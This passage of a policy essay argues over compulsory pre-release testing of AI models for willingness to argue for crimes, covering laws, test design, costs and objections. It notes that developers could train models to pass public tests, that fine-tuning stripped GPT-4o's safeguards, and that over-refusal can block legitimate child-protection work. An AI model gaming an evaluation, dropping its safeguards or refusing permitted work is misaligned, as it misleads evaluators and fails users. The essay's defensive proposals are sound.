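| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful models | Yes, for systemic risks | Probably only manipulation on a large scale |
| EU ban on systems that generate CSAM | No specific test | No, it covers images |
| California SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risk assessment | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | No |
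| California SB 243 | No | Sexual encouragement of known minors |
| Australian online-safety standards | Testing, not clearly before release | Some, including pro-terror material |
| UK Online Safety Act | Risk assessment, for services it covers | Illegal content, which can include text |

SB 53's computing threshold would also be a poor way to decide which models to test for persuasion. Two small, cheap models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were among the most willing to persuade in Kowal and colleagues' study. A testing duty for this harm would make more sense if it depended on how many people could use a model, or on whether children could.

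### Objections to compulsory testing

If the law required a known test, developers could train their models to pass it, as they already could with APE's public statements. The best protection is to test with private statements as well. Kowal and colleagues published the code that generates their topics, so a testing body could use it to generate new ones. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations test many companies' models with questions they keep secret. Comparing public and private scores would also reveal such training. If a model argued for none of 100 public statements but 8 of 100 equally difficult private ones, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons.

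Stricter refusals could hinder people who work to prevent crime. A child-protection trainer may need a chatbot to explain how groomers win a child's trust, and a model that refused to discuss the subject would be less useful and no safer. A release gate should therefore count persuasion attempts, as APE does, instead of rewarding refusals. A developer could also test the model on legitimate requests and require a minimum score, so that a model that refused everything would fail.

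Some prevention work, such as training moderators to recognise terrorist recruitment, needs examples of harmful persuasion. Developers could give vetted organisations access to a less restricted version of a model. Vetting would slow those organisations down, but the alternative is to let anyone get such arguments on request.

Even small developers can easily afford the computing for the worked gate, but writing 1,495 independent statements and checking the grader's labels would take weeks of skilled work. It would be wasteful for every company to repeat this work, so a public body could maintain the statements and run the test for a small fee, which would also keep the statements secret. Longer child-safety tests designed by experts cost more, so a law could reasonably require them only of companies with many users or with products for children.

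Developers of open-weight models can't recall the weights, so they have more reason to test before release than companies that can still change their models afterwards. But a clean result covers only the unaltered model. After Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it argued for 93% to 100% of the statements in each harmful category, and open-weight models are even easier to alter. If models had to keep refusing after such an attack to be approved for release, few open-weight models would pass at present. That would amount to a ban on most open-weight releases, which lawmakers should debate openly instead of introducing it through a testing rule. Requiring only the unaltered model to pass would still protect people who use it as published.

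The remaining objection is that the money might do more good in monitoring after release, which can reveal kinds of misuse that no tester thought of. But skipping the test for persuasion to crime would save only about $13 in computing costs and a share of the work of writing the prompts. If a model received 1,000 requests a day to argue for serious crimes and complied with 90% of them, and the developer took 30 days to find and fix the problem through monitoring, the model would produce 27,000 such arguments before the fix. Developers also can't monitor what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. The choice is harder for expensive tests, such as large experiments on people, because a developer might well get more from watching for real misuse.

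Compulsory tests could also give the public false confidence. UK AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A law could therefore require developers to run specified tests and publish the results by category, without awarding a certificate. A company could then advertise that its model argued for none of 1,495 serious crimes under stated settings, but it couldn't claim that the government had declared the model safe.
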